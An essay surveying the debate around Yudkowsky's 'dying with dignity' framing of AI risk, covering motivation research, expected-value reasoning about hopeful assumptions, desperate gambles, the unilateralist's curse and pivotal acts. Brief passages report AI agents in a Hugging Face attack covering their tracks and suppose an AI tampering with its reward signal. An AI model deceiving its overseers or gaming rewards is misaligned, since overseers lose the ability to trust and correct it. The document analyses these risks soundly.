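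Another participant in that discussion complained that Yudkowsky seemed to think nearly all alignment research would fail but hadn't explained what researchers should do instead, and that some of them felt abandoned. Bensinger suggested trying new approaches to alignment, finding ways to understand what goes on inside AI models, and building teams that could make use of a breakthrough. Researchers who accept the framing still need projects like these, because dignity comes only from work that improves the odds.

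### The charge of giving up

A commenter called AI_WAIFU rejected the framing with an expletive. They wrote that, whatever the odds and whatever the best plan, aiming to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up. They doubted they would fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted. If humanity survived, they didn't want to look back and remember having made dignity their goal.

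This objection matters even if Yudkowsky is right about the odds and about which projects to choose, because people may put less effort into an easier goal. The 60-second summary answers with the example of soldiers in a battle they will probably lose, who resolve to fight to their last breath without persuading themselves that a miracle is coming. Those soldiers sound more heroic than dignified, and another commenter proposed replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the essay. This would keep the log odds and the honesty, and might motivate more people. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* also objects that the phrase "death with dignity" puts dying at the center.

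Replacing the word "dignity" would have a drawback, however, because Yudkowsky also uses it as a quick test of conduct that rules out public hysteria and self-deception without any calculation. Heroism would be a weaker test, since desperate schemes that rarely look dignified can easily look heroic.

Readers reported opposite effects. One felt they were "going crazy" when they saw how many people had upvoted the essay, because they couldn't see it making anyone happier or more productive. Another said the essay, along with a research report whose plan seemed unworkable, had convinced them to try to solve alignment themselves, and they set aside four days that month to see whether they could make progress. A third said they had decided to reorient their life. These are statements of intention by people who chose to comment, and anyone the essay had discouraged from working on AI had less reason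 to do so.

Bensinger loved both the essay and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality, and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation. He would not recommend Yudkowsky's framing to everyone, because people's minds work differently, and he thought people should try several framings and keep whichever works. That is good advice for individuals, who can drop a framing that makes them miserable, but it is less helpful to someone deciding what to publish, because readers can't know how a bleak message will affect them until they have read it.

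### Do bleak messages reduce effort?

Researchers have tested the effect of bleak messages mainly on climate action. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging it among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" text warning that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought and that starving polar bears and rising seas were only a small part of the danger. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Participants then said whether they would share climate information on social media. They could also search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they completed earned one tree for a planting project.

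The bleak text raised willingness to share by 12.1% compared with the control group, the largest gain of any method, but it appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that learning about the consequences of climate change may have made individual action seem futile. Another possible explanation is that participants had less time left for the task, since the methods that reduced tree planting took the longest. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

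In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) gave 3,055 participants in the same project, from six countries, repeated choices between resting for ten seconds and clicking boxes for ten seconds to earn more money for charity. Both options took the same time, so time could not affect the choice. Half of the choices benefited a climate charity and half a food charity. The bleak text raised people's willingness to work for the climate, relative to food, by about 3%, but the researchers found no consistent effect when they estimated motivation itself with a mathematical model. The relative measure also can't show that people worked harder overall, because it would also rise if the text had made them less willing to work for the food charity.

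Other results are less favorable to bleak messages. In *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* (2024), gloomy arguments were no better than neutral information at getting people to sort pictures for an environmental cause, and slightly worse when the researchers pooled their studies. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* (2025) describes a choose-your-own-adventure game about the climate that is the closest of these to the pessimists' message, since every path ends badly. Playing it reduced both climate action and support for climate policies. The researchers suspect hopelessness was the reason but did not test this.

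A frightening message may work better if it leaves people something to do. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods among 7,624 American adults. Imagining oneself in a terrible but preventable future increased intentions to act the most, and it also increased fear and anger. The study measured only what people said they would do, and the tree-planting results show how far that can differ from what they do.

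Bleak messages can also make people suspicious. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, asked 521 British adults to rate how manipulative they found headlines, from 1 to 7. In the control group, doom headlines averaged 4.4 and ordinary climate headlines 3.3. People who found the doom headlines more manipulative also intended to do less about climate change, though people who cared less to begin with may have been quicker to see manipulation.

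This evidence bears more on what pessimists should tell the public than on how they should motivate themselves. The participants spent a few minutes on an online survey, whereas Yudkowsky was writing largely for people who had already spent years on the problem. Most of the messages described how bad climate change could get, but his essay is about how unlikely success is. None of the experiments gave participants a substitute goal such as dignity, which is the part he expects to help. A fair test would take people who already think humanity is probably doomed, randomly assign them different framings, and compare how much useful work they did over the following year.

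### Success without dignity

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, challenged the belief that failure is nearly certain, which is what makes it hard to stay motivated. He thought luck and ordinary effort might be enough, and gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with minimal dignity, meaning that the field working on the risk hardly grows and makes no very surprising discoveries.

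Karnofsky thought that AI systems about as capable as people might turn out to be easy to align. They would pick up human concepts from the text used in training, and a little further training might be enough to get them to do what their supervisors intended. Companies could also train AI "watchdogs" to look for danger in other AIs. If this worked, well-behaved AIs could come to outnumber dangerous ones. The well-behaved AIs might find a cheap way to align stronger systems, help demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments imposed standards, or fix security holes fast enough to contain extremely capable AIs.

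Karnofsky considered three objections: that AI might race past the human level too quickly, that human-level AI might develop dangerous ambitions, and that a few hostile AIs might cause a catastrophe even if friendly ones far outnumbered them. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. But if each had an independent 40% chance of being right, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of them was. Someone could therefore accept Karnofsky's 10% and still expect humanity to fail. He disagrees with people who put the chance of success near zero.

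Karnofsky's view that flawed efforts can succeed matters for motivation because it makes more kinds of work worth doing. He wrote that successful projects often look like a mess up close, and that a bed net full of holes can still prevent malaria. People who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to value little besides buying time and supporting brilliant researchers. Karnofsky also saw value in security work, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators. He suspected that waiting for a miracle suited people who would rather do research than deal with public relations. He was not looking for comfort in his view. His estimates of how long he would live swung widely without affecting his daily life, and he thought he would enjoy work that assumed doom at least as much.

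One commenter questioned his hope that AIs would learn to do what their supervisors wanted. An advanced AI might be unsure whether its rewards came from pleasing its supervisors or from the physical signal that recorded their approval. If the second possibility was easy to test, the AI might test it even if it thought the first was more likely. Another commenter expected governments to intervene directly once the risks became obvious.

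Events since then have both supported and weakened Karnofsky's argument. He was encouraged that the best models of 2023 had been trained very little by trial and error, though he guessed that this would change. It did, and companies now train AI agents heavily on whether they complete long tasks. He also hoped that AIs would be caught deceiving their supervisors often enough for training to discourage it. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack still tried to cover their tracks, although people did find out. The attack also demonstrated the danger to the public, which was one of the ways Karnofsky thought humanity might be saved.

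## Whether to plan around hopeful assumptions

Someone who gives every plan a poor chance can make one look good by assuming whatever it needs. They might reason that their plan works only if alignment is easy, that everyone will die anyway if it is hard, and that they should therefore act as if it is easy. They are making a hopeful assumption, which they think is unlikely to be true but rely on because their plan fails otherwise. The imagined questioner in Yudkowsky's essay on dignity argues this way for a clever scheme, adding that all of humanity's expected utility lies in the worlds where the scheme is feasible. Yudkowsky rejects the argument for several reasons, some stronger than others because the argument starts from something true.

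### What the argument gets right

Effort matters only in worlds where it can change the outcome. If humanity is sure to die in one possible world and sure to survive in another, nobody's work makes a difference to survival in either, and a planner can ignore both. The value of a project is therefore a sum over the ways the world might be:

gain = sum of (probability of each world) × (rise in survival probability in that world)

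One pessimist sold their family's OpenAI shares mainly on this kind of reasoning. Money is useful only to people alive to spend it, and in most futures where the pessimist and their partner were still alive in 2040, they expected the shares to be worthless. The pessimist has also planted avocado trees, which take about a decade to bear fruit. But they used the overall chance of survival to decide how much work to put into saving the world, and they admit to playing a lot of video games.

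The argument for planning around a hopeful assumption leaves out the probability that the assumption is true. Suppose one plan would raise survival by 20 percentage points if its assumption held, but that assumption is only 1% likely. Another plan would raise survival by 5 points, and its assumption is 10% likely. If both planners take their assumptions for granted, the first plan looks four times as good. Weighted by probability, the first plan adds 0.2 points and the second adds 0.5.

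The argument also wrongly equates "my plan fails if this is false" with "everyone dies if this is false". A treaty campaign fails if governments refuse to sign, but safety work inside AI companies might still succeed. A campaigner who plans only for worlds with a treaty therefore ignores some worlds in which people could survive without one.

### A hard world and a milder one

An invented example shows how far a planner can focus on a hopeful scenario without pretending it is likely. Suppose someone assigns a 90% probability to a hard world, where humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and 10% to a milder world, where the chance is 30%. The overall chance of survival is then 3.09%. Project X would double the odds of survival in the hard world only, while Project Y would raise them by 15% in the milder world only.

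| | Hard world | Milder world | Gain in overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this world | 90% | 10% | |
| Survival with neither project | 0.1% | 30% | |
| Survival with project X | 0.2% | 30% | 0.09 points |
| Survival with project Y | 0.1% | 33% | 0.30 points |

Y adds more than three times as much as X, although it is 90% likely to achieve nothing. X does better on average log odds, the measure that failed the lottery objection, gaining 0.9 bits to Y's 0.02, because a bit gained in a nearly hopeless world counts as much as one gained in a promising world.

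A person can choose Y and still believe the odds are nine to one that the world is hard. Someone who pretended the world was milder would also choose Y, but would expect it to raise survival by 3 points instead of 0.3 and might give up ten times too much for it.

The choice between X and Y depends on the 10% probability assigned to the milder world. The two projects are equally good when that probability is about 3.2%, and at 1% X is more than three times as good as Y. Two pessimists who agree about what each project does in each world can therefore be right, by their own estimates, to back different projects if they disagree about how likely the milder world is.

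### How assumptions pile up

Yudkowsky doubts that people stop at one assumption. Each time they run into another unpleasant fact, they tell themselves that they are doomed if it's true, so they may as well assume it isn't. If five independent assumptions each have a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 100,000. He adds that people who think this way usually don't notice they are doing it, let alone count their assumptions.

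Probabilities need to be multiplied with care, as Yudkowsky himself explained in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction market prices implied 74%. Trump was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed. A forecaster should estimate the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones went well, and should also look for ways to succeed without passing every stage.

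The same correction can rescue some hopeful plans, because one assumption can make another more likely. Slow AI progress, for example, would give governments more time to negotiate a treaty. If each of five assumptions is 10% likely on its own, but each one after the first is 60% likely once the earlier ones hold, all five hold 1.3% of the time. That is about 1,300 times as often as the simple multiplication gives. Other assumptions make each other less likely. A plan that needs both slow AI progress and an early, frightening demonstration of what AI can do may be less likely to work than the simple multiplication gives.

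Optimists also rely on many assumptions. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* calls the safety plan Google published in April 2025 the best from any leading AI company, but identifies eight conditions it depends on. For instance, capabilities must improve without unexpectedly large jumps, which Google states openly, and an AI useful enough to solve alignment must not itself threaten humanity's existence. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be 43%. At 70% each, it would be 6%.

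The proposed remedy is to pursue several courses of action that depend on different conditions. If three independent conditions each have a 30% chance of being true, there is a 2.7% chance that all of them are and a 66% chance that at least one is. Google's plan takes this approach to a small extent, since it tries to stop a model from pursuing bad goals and also to limit the damage if one does.

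These objections don't rule out making a single assumption, provided the planner states it openly and keeps track of it. Yudkowsky nearly concedes this when he says that if there were a sound expected-utility argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, people would get to make only one such assumption, ever. The limit of one is somewhat arbitrary, because the total probability matters more than the number of assumptions. Three independent assumptions with a 50% chance each have a 12.5% chance of all being true, which is much better than one assumption at 1%.

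Assumptions are hard to count anyway, because one sentence can contain many of them. *Introducing Plan A* presents a year-by-year scenario, running to 2040, in which America has extra foresight and makes only good choices while every other country behaves naturally. If America had an 80% chance of choosing well in each of 14 years, it would choose well in all of them about 4% of the time. But *Introducing Plan A* states this assumption openly, and offers the plan partly as a standard against which voters can measure politicians' proposals. The same assumption is harder to correct when it is unstated. *Foundational Beliefs* (2026) criticizes many AI safety strategies for relying on an idealized government, and cites the conflict between the US Department of War and Anthropic as a reason to doubt that the real government would do what those strategies require.

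### Schemes that look better than they are

Yudkowsky also thinks that people overrate their schemes even when the assumption behind them is true. He expects aligning superhuman AI to go wrong as rocket prototypes and computer security do, only worse. He says a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance in a field like this has no chance in real life. If a scheme seemed certain to work even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance.

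Those figures are too neat to take literally, but there is good reason to expect some shrinkage. Suppose 1 in 100 alignment schemes would work, and a skilled reviewer approves every working scheme and a fifth of the rest. The reviewer will approve about 21 schemes out of 100, and only one will work. In most of engineering, tests would weed out the other 20. But nobody can safely run the decisive test on a superhuman AI, so a scheme that doesn't work can keep its supporters until it is too late.

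This is a reason to lower the estimates for every plan, including the sober ones, and lowering them all equally would leave their ranking unchanged. Hopeful plans probably need a larger reduction because their supporters often chose the hopeful assumption to save the plan. In the two-world example, suppose the planner has overestimated both the probability of the milder world and Y's effect there by a factor of two. Correcting both errors lowers Y's gain from 0.30 points to 0.08, slightly less than X's, though neither error alone would have changed the ranking.

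Marking everything down to zero would be a mistake as well. Silver's 2% was sober and carefully argued, and it was far too low.

### What a surviving world would look like

Yudkowsky thinks that in the worlds where humanity survives, people faced the facts and worked to improve terrible odds until something turned out to be easier than they expected. They also had the resources and sanity to use that opening. He calls this his most fundamental objection to planning around hopeful assumptions. Such openings do occur, but the particular miracle a plan depends on probably won't. People convinced that their own miracle is coming may also miss a different one.

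An opening of some kind is certainly more likely than any particular one, but it is less clear whether survival would require a surprise that people recognize and exploit. In the two-world example, 97% of humanity's chance of survival comes from the milder world, where 30% of futures go well without either project. Humanity would survive mostly in futures where the problem had been easier all along, whether or not anyone noticed in time. Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* describes futures of this kind.

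Yudkowsky could answer that a milder world would itself be the pleasant surprise he means. In that case, the objection no longer counts against project Y, which is a way of preparing for that surprise. It still counts against someone who has stopped believing in the hard world, because that person has no reason to watch for openings there.

### Playing to outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish proposes a way to pursue an unlikely success without pretending it is likely. He takes the idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A good player who is badly behind works out which cards could still win the game, called outs, and plays so that drawing one of them would win. Players in that position are tempted to limit the damage and pick up small gains instead, which nearly always leads to defeat. For AI risk, an out is an unlikely development that would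 make survival possible.

Suppose a player has one draw left, and 2 of the 20 cards in the deck would win. The player should plan around drawing one of those two cards, even though the defeat will be heavier if neither comes. The player can do this without believing the chance is higher than 10%.

People have to find an out before they can play to it, and Ladish warns against settling for the closest thing to one. He suggests searching for alignment methods that might work, for exceptionally talented researchers, or for policies that would buy time. He also distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from things that must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose survival needs three independent things, with chances of 10%, 20% and 5%. A researcher who raises the last from 5% to 15% raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.3%. The researcher is relying on the other two, which are unlikely,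 but if either fails, everyone dies whatever the researcher does. In that case the tempting argument is sound, as long as the researcher keeps the 10% and the 20% in the calculation.

A planner can test an assumption by asking whether humanity could survive if it were false. If humanity could not, planning on the assumption gives up no chance of survival. Otherwise, the planner is neglecting some real chances and needs to show that the plan is worth the loss.

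According to several comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the comparison with cards is weakest on the most important point, because Magic players know what is in their decks and nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. One commenter recommended imagining someone screaming, over and over, that you do not know all your outs. People forget to ask whether anyone on Earth will think of a better approach, and then a bad plan looks like the only one left. Another commenter expected that a hundred people playing to their own outs would often work at cross-purposes. Someone defending the idea replied that they knew of no outs yet, but were working on things that an out would probably require.

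### Why long shots are hard to stick to

Hopeful assumptions appeal to people who can't work without confidence. In *On Doing the Improbable* (2018), Yudkowsky wrote that most people seem to need about a 70% chance of success to carry on with a group project through bad times, unless they are madly driven to finish it. He thought that to persevere with projects like his, they would have had to believe success was about ten times as likely as he did, and that no honest method of estimation would have produced such figures. A team that needs a 70% chance of success but has a 7% chance must find another source of motivation, give up, or start assuming its problems away.

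The 70% is one man's impression, but experiments have found a related reluctance. Young (2022), in *People avoid unlikely opportunities, even when taking the chance costs nothing*, describes seven studies by Emily Prinsloo and colleagues with 2,890 adults. In one, 40% of people offered a free gamble with a 1% chance of $99 refused it, compared with 1.4% of those offered a 99% chance of $1, although the two gambles are worth the same on average. In another, the prize was $1 and the answer was already set to "yes", but 22% of the people with a 1% chance switched it to "no".

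The researchers think people treat a 1% chance as practically zero. Participants refused less often when encouraged to see that turning down a 1% chance meant accepting a 0% chance. Pessimists could use the same reminder, which requires no false belief. But the experiments involved a single click, so they can't show what keeps someone at a difficult job for ten years. In *Be more ambitious*, career advisers similarly report that people often want to feel sure they have done some good, even when a small chance of achieving far more might help others more.

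Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had solved the problem without self-deception or extraordinary charisma, and later added that paying people well is known to help. One reader had interviewed product managers at technology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, who said they could not run a project there without presenting success as nearly certain. They therefore chose an intermediate goal that was almost sure to be achievable, was useful in itself, and brought the harder goal closer. Others recommend judging a series of attempts as a whole. Ten independent projects with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. That works for research bets, where one success in ten may be enough, but humanity cannot make repeated attempts to survive superhuman AI.

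Low motivation can also be a polite form of disagreement. A skeptical commenter imagined Bob, who doubts Alice's project but can't explain why, so he tells her it is important. He then does no work on it and blames his motivation. Alice tries to fix his motivation when she should be finding out why he thinks the project will fail.

### Preparing for an unknown opening or betting on a named one

Yudkowsky was recommending general preparation before he wrote the essay. In a September 2021 chat that MIRI later published, he said he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that people could only prepare for an unknown miracle. His example was a sizable team of trustworthy machine-learning researchers who would not publish their results, though he did not know how to build one. He had a few ideas for the team to try, which he called stupid, but he wanted it mainly because he thought almost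 any breakthrough in alignment would need such a team. Turning a breakthrough into a working system would take time, and if the earlier steps were already public, less careful developers would need only a few months to catch up.

Even this preparation relied on a guess about where the opening would come. When a participant in the same chat asked about making the public afraid of AI research, Yudkowsky replied that this might gain a few months or a couple of years but lose a great deal of goodwill, and that officials might turn the fear into a reason to build the technology first. Yudkowsky was right that openings can come as a surprise, but the one that MIRI later acted on, the public reaction to ChatGPT, was political, and a closed research team would have been little use for it. Money, capable staff and a reputation for honesty would have helped in either case. One commenter on Ladish's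 essay compared this kind of preparation to tidying up code without knowing where the bugs are.

By contrast, an August 2026 *FAQ* on reprogenetics, which means selecting or editing the genes of future children, names its out. It argues that outs are scarce and that human intelligence enhancement is one, because cleverer people might find another way to avoid disaster even if they could not solve alignment. It concedes that the method is almost useless if superhuman AI arrives within 15 years. The case for it therefore rests on the chance of a later arrival. Suppose superhuman AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet come, and enhancement would save the world in 40 years instead of 50. The gain is the chance that AI would have arrived between those dates:

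0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.128 − 0.077 ≈ 5 percentage points

With a 10% chance each year, the gain is about 1 point. This calculation includes the probability of the unlikely assumption, which the tempting argument leaves out, but it assumes that enhancement would eventually save the world. If enhancement had only a 20% chance of doing so, the gains would fall to 1 point and 0.2 points. The gains also depend heavily on the forecast. If superhuman AI has a 30% chance of arriving each year, the chance of getting through the first 40 years without it is less than one in a million.

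To choose between the two approaches, a planner has to multiply the chance of an opening by how much the preparation would help if it appeared. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some useful opening appears, and that general preparation would then raise the chance of survival by 4 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.2 points. A specialized project that would raise the chance of survival by 15 points if one particular opening appeared does better only if that opening is more than about 1.3% likely. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses, but they show why a specialized project has to help much more than general preparation to make up for depending on a single opening.

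It may have that advantage if hardly anyone else is working on it. The FAQ gives readers a choice between being the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on speeding up human intelligence enhancement. A pessimist who thinks enhancement is less promising than the other two could still do more good there, because the first few people in a field can take on its most useful work.

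## Risky gambles when there seems little left to lose

When a project fails, its backers usually lose only time and money. A desperate gamble can also lower everyone else's chance of survival. People who propose one tend to answer that this chance is already close to zero, which is sometimes a good answer. Gambles that involve lying, lawbreaking or violence also raise moral questions, but a gamble that breaks no moral rule can still be a bad bet.

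### Why a losing side should take risks

In ice hockey, a team that is a goal behind near the end often replaces its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) calculated when coaches should do this, using scoring rates from the National Hockey League's 2015–16 season. With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team had a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When a team pulled its goalkeeper, its own chance rose to 1.97% and its opponents' to 4.30%, so on average it would concede more goals than it scored. But losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, and a tying goal can avert the loss. At these rates, pulling the goalkeeper for the last minute raises the chance of tying from about 4% to about 10%.

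Asness and Brown worked backward from the last ten seconds of a hockey game, comparing the league points a team could expect from pulling its goalkeeper immediately with those it could expect from waiting. They found that a team one goal down should pull with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two goals down with 13 minutes left. Coaches usually wait until little more than a minute remains. Asness and Brown call the move insurance because it makes the team less likely to lose.

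The same logic applies whenever only a threshold counts. Suppose a result follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and anything above t is a success. The chance of success is

1 − Φ((t − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the mean is 2 below the threshold and s is 1, the chance is 2.3%. A risky plan that doubles s and lowers the mean by another 0.5 raises the chance to 10.6%, although it makes the average result worse. A side whose mean is 2 above the threshold should play safe, since doubling s would cut its chance from 97.7% to 84.1%.

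Survival is a threshold too, so pessimists have good reason to consider risky plans, but they lack the hockey analysts' data. Asness and Brown could count goals over 2,206 minutes of play in which one team had pulled its goalkeeper. An early draft of their paper still used scoring rates that were 40% too low for those minutes, until another statistician caught the mistake. The correction moved the best time to pull by only 30 seconds. Nobody has comparable records for attempts to save the world from AI. A coach also risks only one team's result in a single game, and the team can play again.

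### How good a gamble has to be

Suppose humanity has a 2% chance of survival, and someone proposes a gamble that would either rescue humanity outright or fail and halve the chance that remains. If they are right that it has a 5% chance of success, the chance of survival becomes

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) = 5.95%

That is almost triple the original chance. But if the gamble really has a 0.5% chance of success, the total is 0.005 + (0.995 × 0.01), or about 1.5%, so attempting it lowers humanity's chance by a quarter. The gamble breaks even when its chance of success is about 1%.

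More generally, write S for the survival probability without the gamble, and k for the fraction of it that would be left after a failure. The gamble is worth taking, as far as survival is concerned, only if its chance of success is above

S(1 − k)/(1 − kS)

| Survival without the gamble | Break-even if failure halves it | Break-even if failure destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% |
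| 2% | 1.0% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

People with little to lose can accept worse gambles. But as the break-even chance of success falls, they have to distinguish between smaller probabilities. Someone who puts survival at 0.1% needs to know whether a scheme's chance of success is 0.5% or 0.005%, and nobody can tell those apart by thinking about it.

In the 2% example, the gamble does harm only if the proposer has overestimated its chances by a factor of almost five or more. An error that large would be absurd in hockey, but it is modest in AI strategy. Colleagues at MIRI have differed by more than that about the chance of avoiding disaster, and inventors tend to overrate their own schemes.

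Underestimating humanity's chance of survival can do the same damage. If that chance is really 20%, a gamble with a true 5% chance of success lowers it to 14.5%. The gamble looks excellent to a pessimist who is convinced the chance of survival is 2%. But a pessimist who respects a colleague's estimate of 18% might average the two to get 10%, and the gamble would then lower the chance of survival slightly, to 9.75%.

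### What else failure can cost

Acting now also gives up the chance to learn more first. Suppose a scheme has a 10% chance of being sound. If it is sound, it would work 20% of the time, and otherwise it would never work. Suppose also that the chance of survival is 2% without the scheme, and that trying it and failing would halve that chance. Trying the scheme at once would raise the chance of survival to about 3.0%. If researchers could first find out whether the scheme is sound, and try it only if it is, the chance would rise to about 3.9%. Studying the scheme first is therefore better unless the chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime is nearly 50% or higher. A pessimist who expects superhuman AI very soon would put that chance higher than someone who expects it later.

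Failed gambles also use up money, skilled people and public trust. Yudkowsky thinks desperate schemes usually do harm, partly because they take resources from work that would prepare humanity for an unexpected opportunity. He also thinks they attract people who dismiss counterarguments by saying everyone is doomed otherwise. If humanity's remaining chance depends on officials listening to AI researchers, a reckless act by a few researchers could reduce that chance even if nobody was hurt.

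A failed gamble then makes another look more reasonable. Once the chance of survival has fallen from 2% to 1%, a second gamble of the same kind needs only about a 0.5% chance of success to break even. The arithmetic is correct, and it would be good advice if the second gamble really had a 1% chance. But if none of the schemes ever had a chance, three of them would reduce humanity's chance of survival from 2% to 0.25%, and the people responsible could have defended each one with the same calculation.

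The argument also depends on extinction being the worst possible outcome. In hockey, the margin of defeat doesn't matter, but a permanent tyranny or a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. If survival is worth 100, extinction 0 and such a future −100, the gamble with a 5% chance of success raises expected value from 2 to 5.95. A 4% chance of the terrible future in place of extinction would cancel that gain. If that future is worth −1,000, a 0.4% chance would be enough. Even if extinction were certain, a failed gamble that brought it forward by ten years would deprive eight billion people of those years.

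### When the most optimistic person decides

Even a group of careful, well-meaning people will gamble too often if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations where each of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each decides by their own estimate of whether it would do good. If each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

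1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people can each take a gamble alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will take it. This can happen even if nobody is selfish and the estimates are accurate on average, because the person who acts is the one who most overestimates the gamble's value. The winner of an auction tends to overpay for the same reason.

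Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He eventually left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he chose badly. But his reasoning depended on his estimate of how bad things would be if he did nothing, and he later revised that estimate.

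Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts. Someone who can't consult the others can lower their estimate of the act's value by assuming that everyone else in a position to do it has decided against it. In one version of their model, where the value of an act and the errors in judging it vary equally widely, each of four people should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. People can also keep their opinions but leave the decision to a law, an agreed decision-maker or a majority vote. If ten people vote and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least six would approve a harmful act is about 0.015%.

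However, voting can block good gambles. Suppose a gamble is good, but each of the ten has only a 30% chance of recognizing this. If anyone may act alone, there is a 97% chance that someone will. If a majority must approve, the chance of approval is under 5%. Pessimists who think most people misunderstand AI risk will expect votes to go wrong in this way.

Some historical cases support them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history on the whole, a concession that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. But they suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some rashness did them good. Neither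 point is much help in judging gambles with AI, because a failed gamble with a very powerful AI might end the world, which Ellsberg could not have done even if he was wrong.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the problem affects people who take their own estimates at face value, but mostly not those who allow for their own fallibility. Pessimists have an extra reason to allow for it, because many of them have read the same essays and may share the same mistakes. If ten people's errors matched perfectly, the chance that any of them would act wrongly would fall to 10%, but whenever one was wrong, all ten would vote for the mistake. They would need advice from people who had reached their views differently.

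### The dispute over pivotal acts

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued that a careful company could not save the world just by building a safe AI, because less careful rivals would catch up within months or a few years and build a dangerous one. The careful company would have to use its AI for what he calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world.

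His usual example is destroying the specialized chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't advocate this and picked it because it slightly overstates how much power would be needed. He also says there is no mild version, because an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't stop the rivals, and if people could stop them without its help, they could do so now.

Yudkowsky uses the idea mainly to test alignment proposals, by asking whether they would work on an AI capable of something so large. He thinks humanity is not on course to develop one that would work. By his estimates, a company that tried a pivotal act with today's methods would most likely kill everyone, so the gamble would fail the break-even test.

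Some people nevertheless treated pivotal acts as a plan. The AI researcher Andrew Critch had met at least a dozen who seriously thought that the first company with an aligned AI should shut down the others by force. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, published in April 2022, Critch argued that such a plan does harm before anyone carries it out. A company with this plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it, and its own staff would distrust one another. Rivals would hear of the plan from departing employees, fear an attack and race harder. If the company got a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

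These harms lower the survival probability S in the break-even calculation from the day a company adopts the plan, even if the gamble never takes place. Critch also thought the argument for acting alone had a gap, because a company close to building such an AI could show neutral, influential outsiders what its systems can do, and those outsiders could then help regulate the technology. Critch wanted humanity to be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but objected to AI companies building and controlling that capability.

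One commenter replied that people who favor pivotal acts have considered governments but given up on persuading them, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another, commenting on *Pivotal Act Intentions* on the forum LessWrong, asked what the company that carried out a pivotal act would do the next day, when every government on Earth would consider it an enemy. This is a serious gap in the plan, because a pivotal act has to keep rivals from starting again, and the company would need to stay in control for as long as that took.

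Two months later, Critch proposed in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many states and companies could each carry out part of a world-changing safety measure. Critch's example was a global network able to shut down equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen a shocking example to be frank about how drastic any sufficient measure would be.

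Another commenter thought the disagreement came partly from different survival probabilities, since people who are nearly sure of doom will favor acts that increase variance. Bensinger accepted this as a general point but rejected it as an account of pivotal acts, which he compared to a specific key for a specific lock rather than a last desperate gamble. He thought safety-conscious companies would already be slower than their rivals, so extra partners and procedures could make them too late. He also wrote, "First and foremost, do not destroy the world by your own hands."

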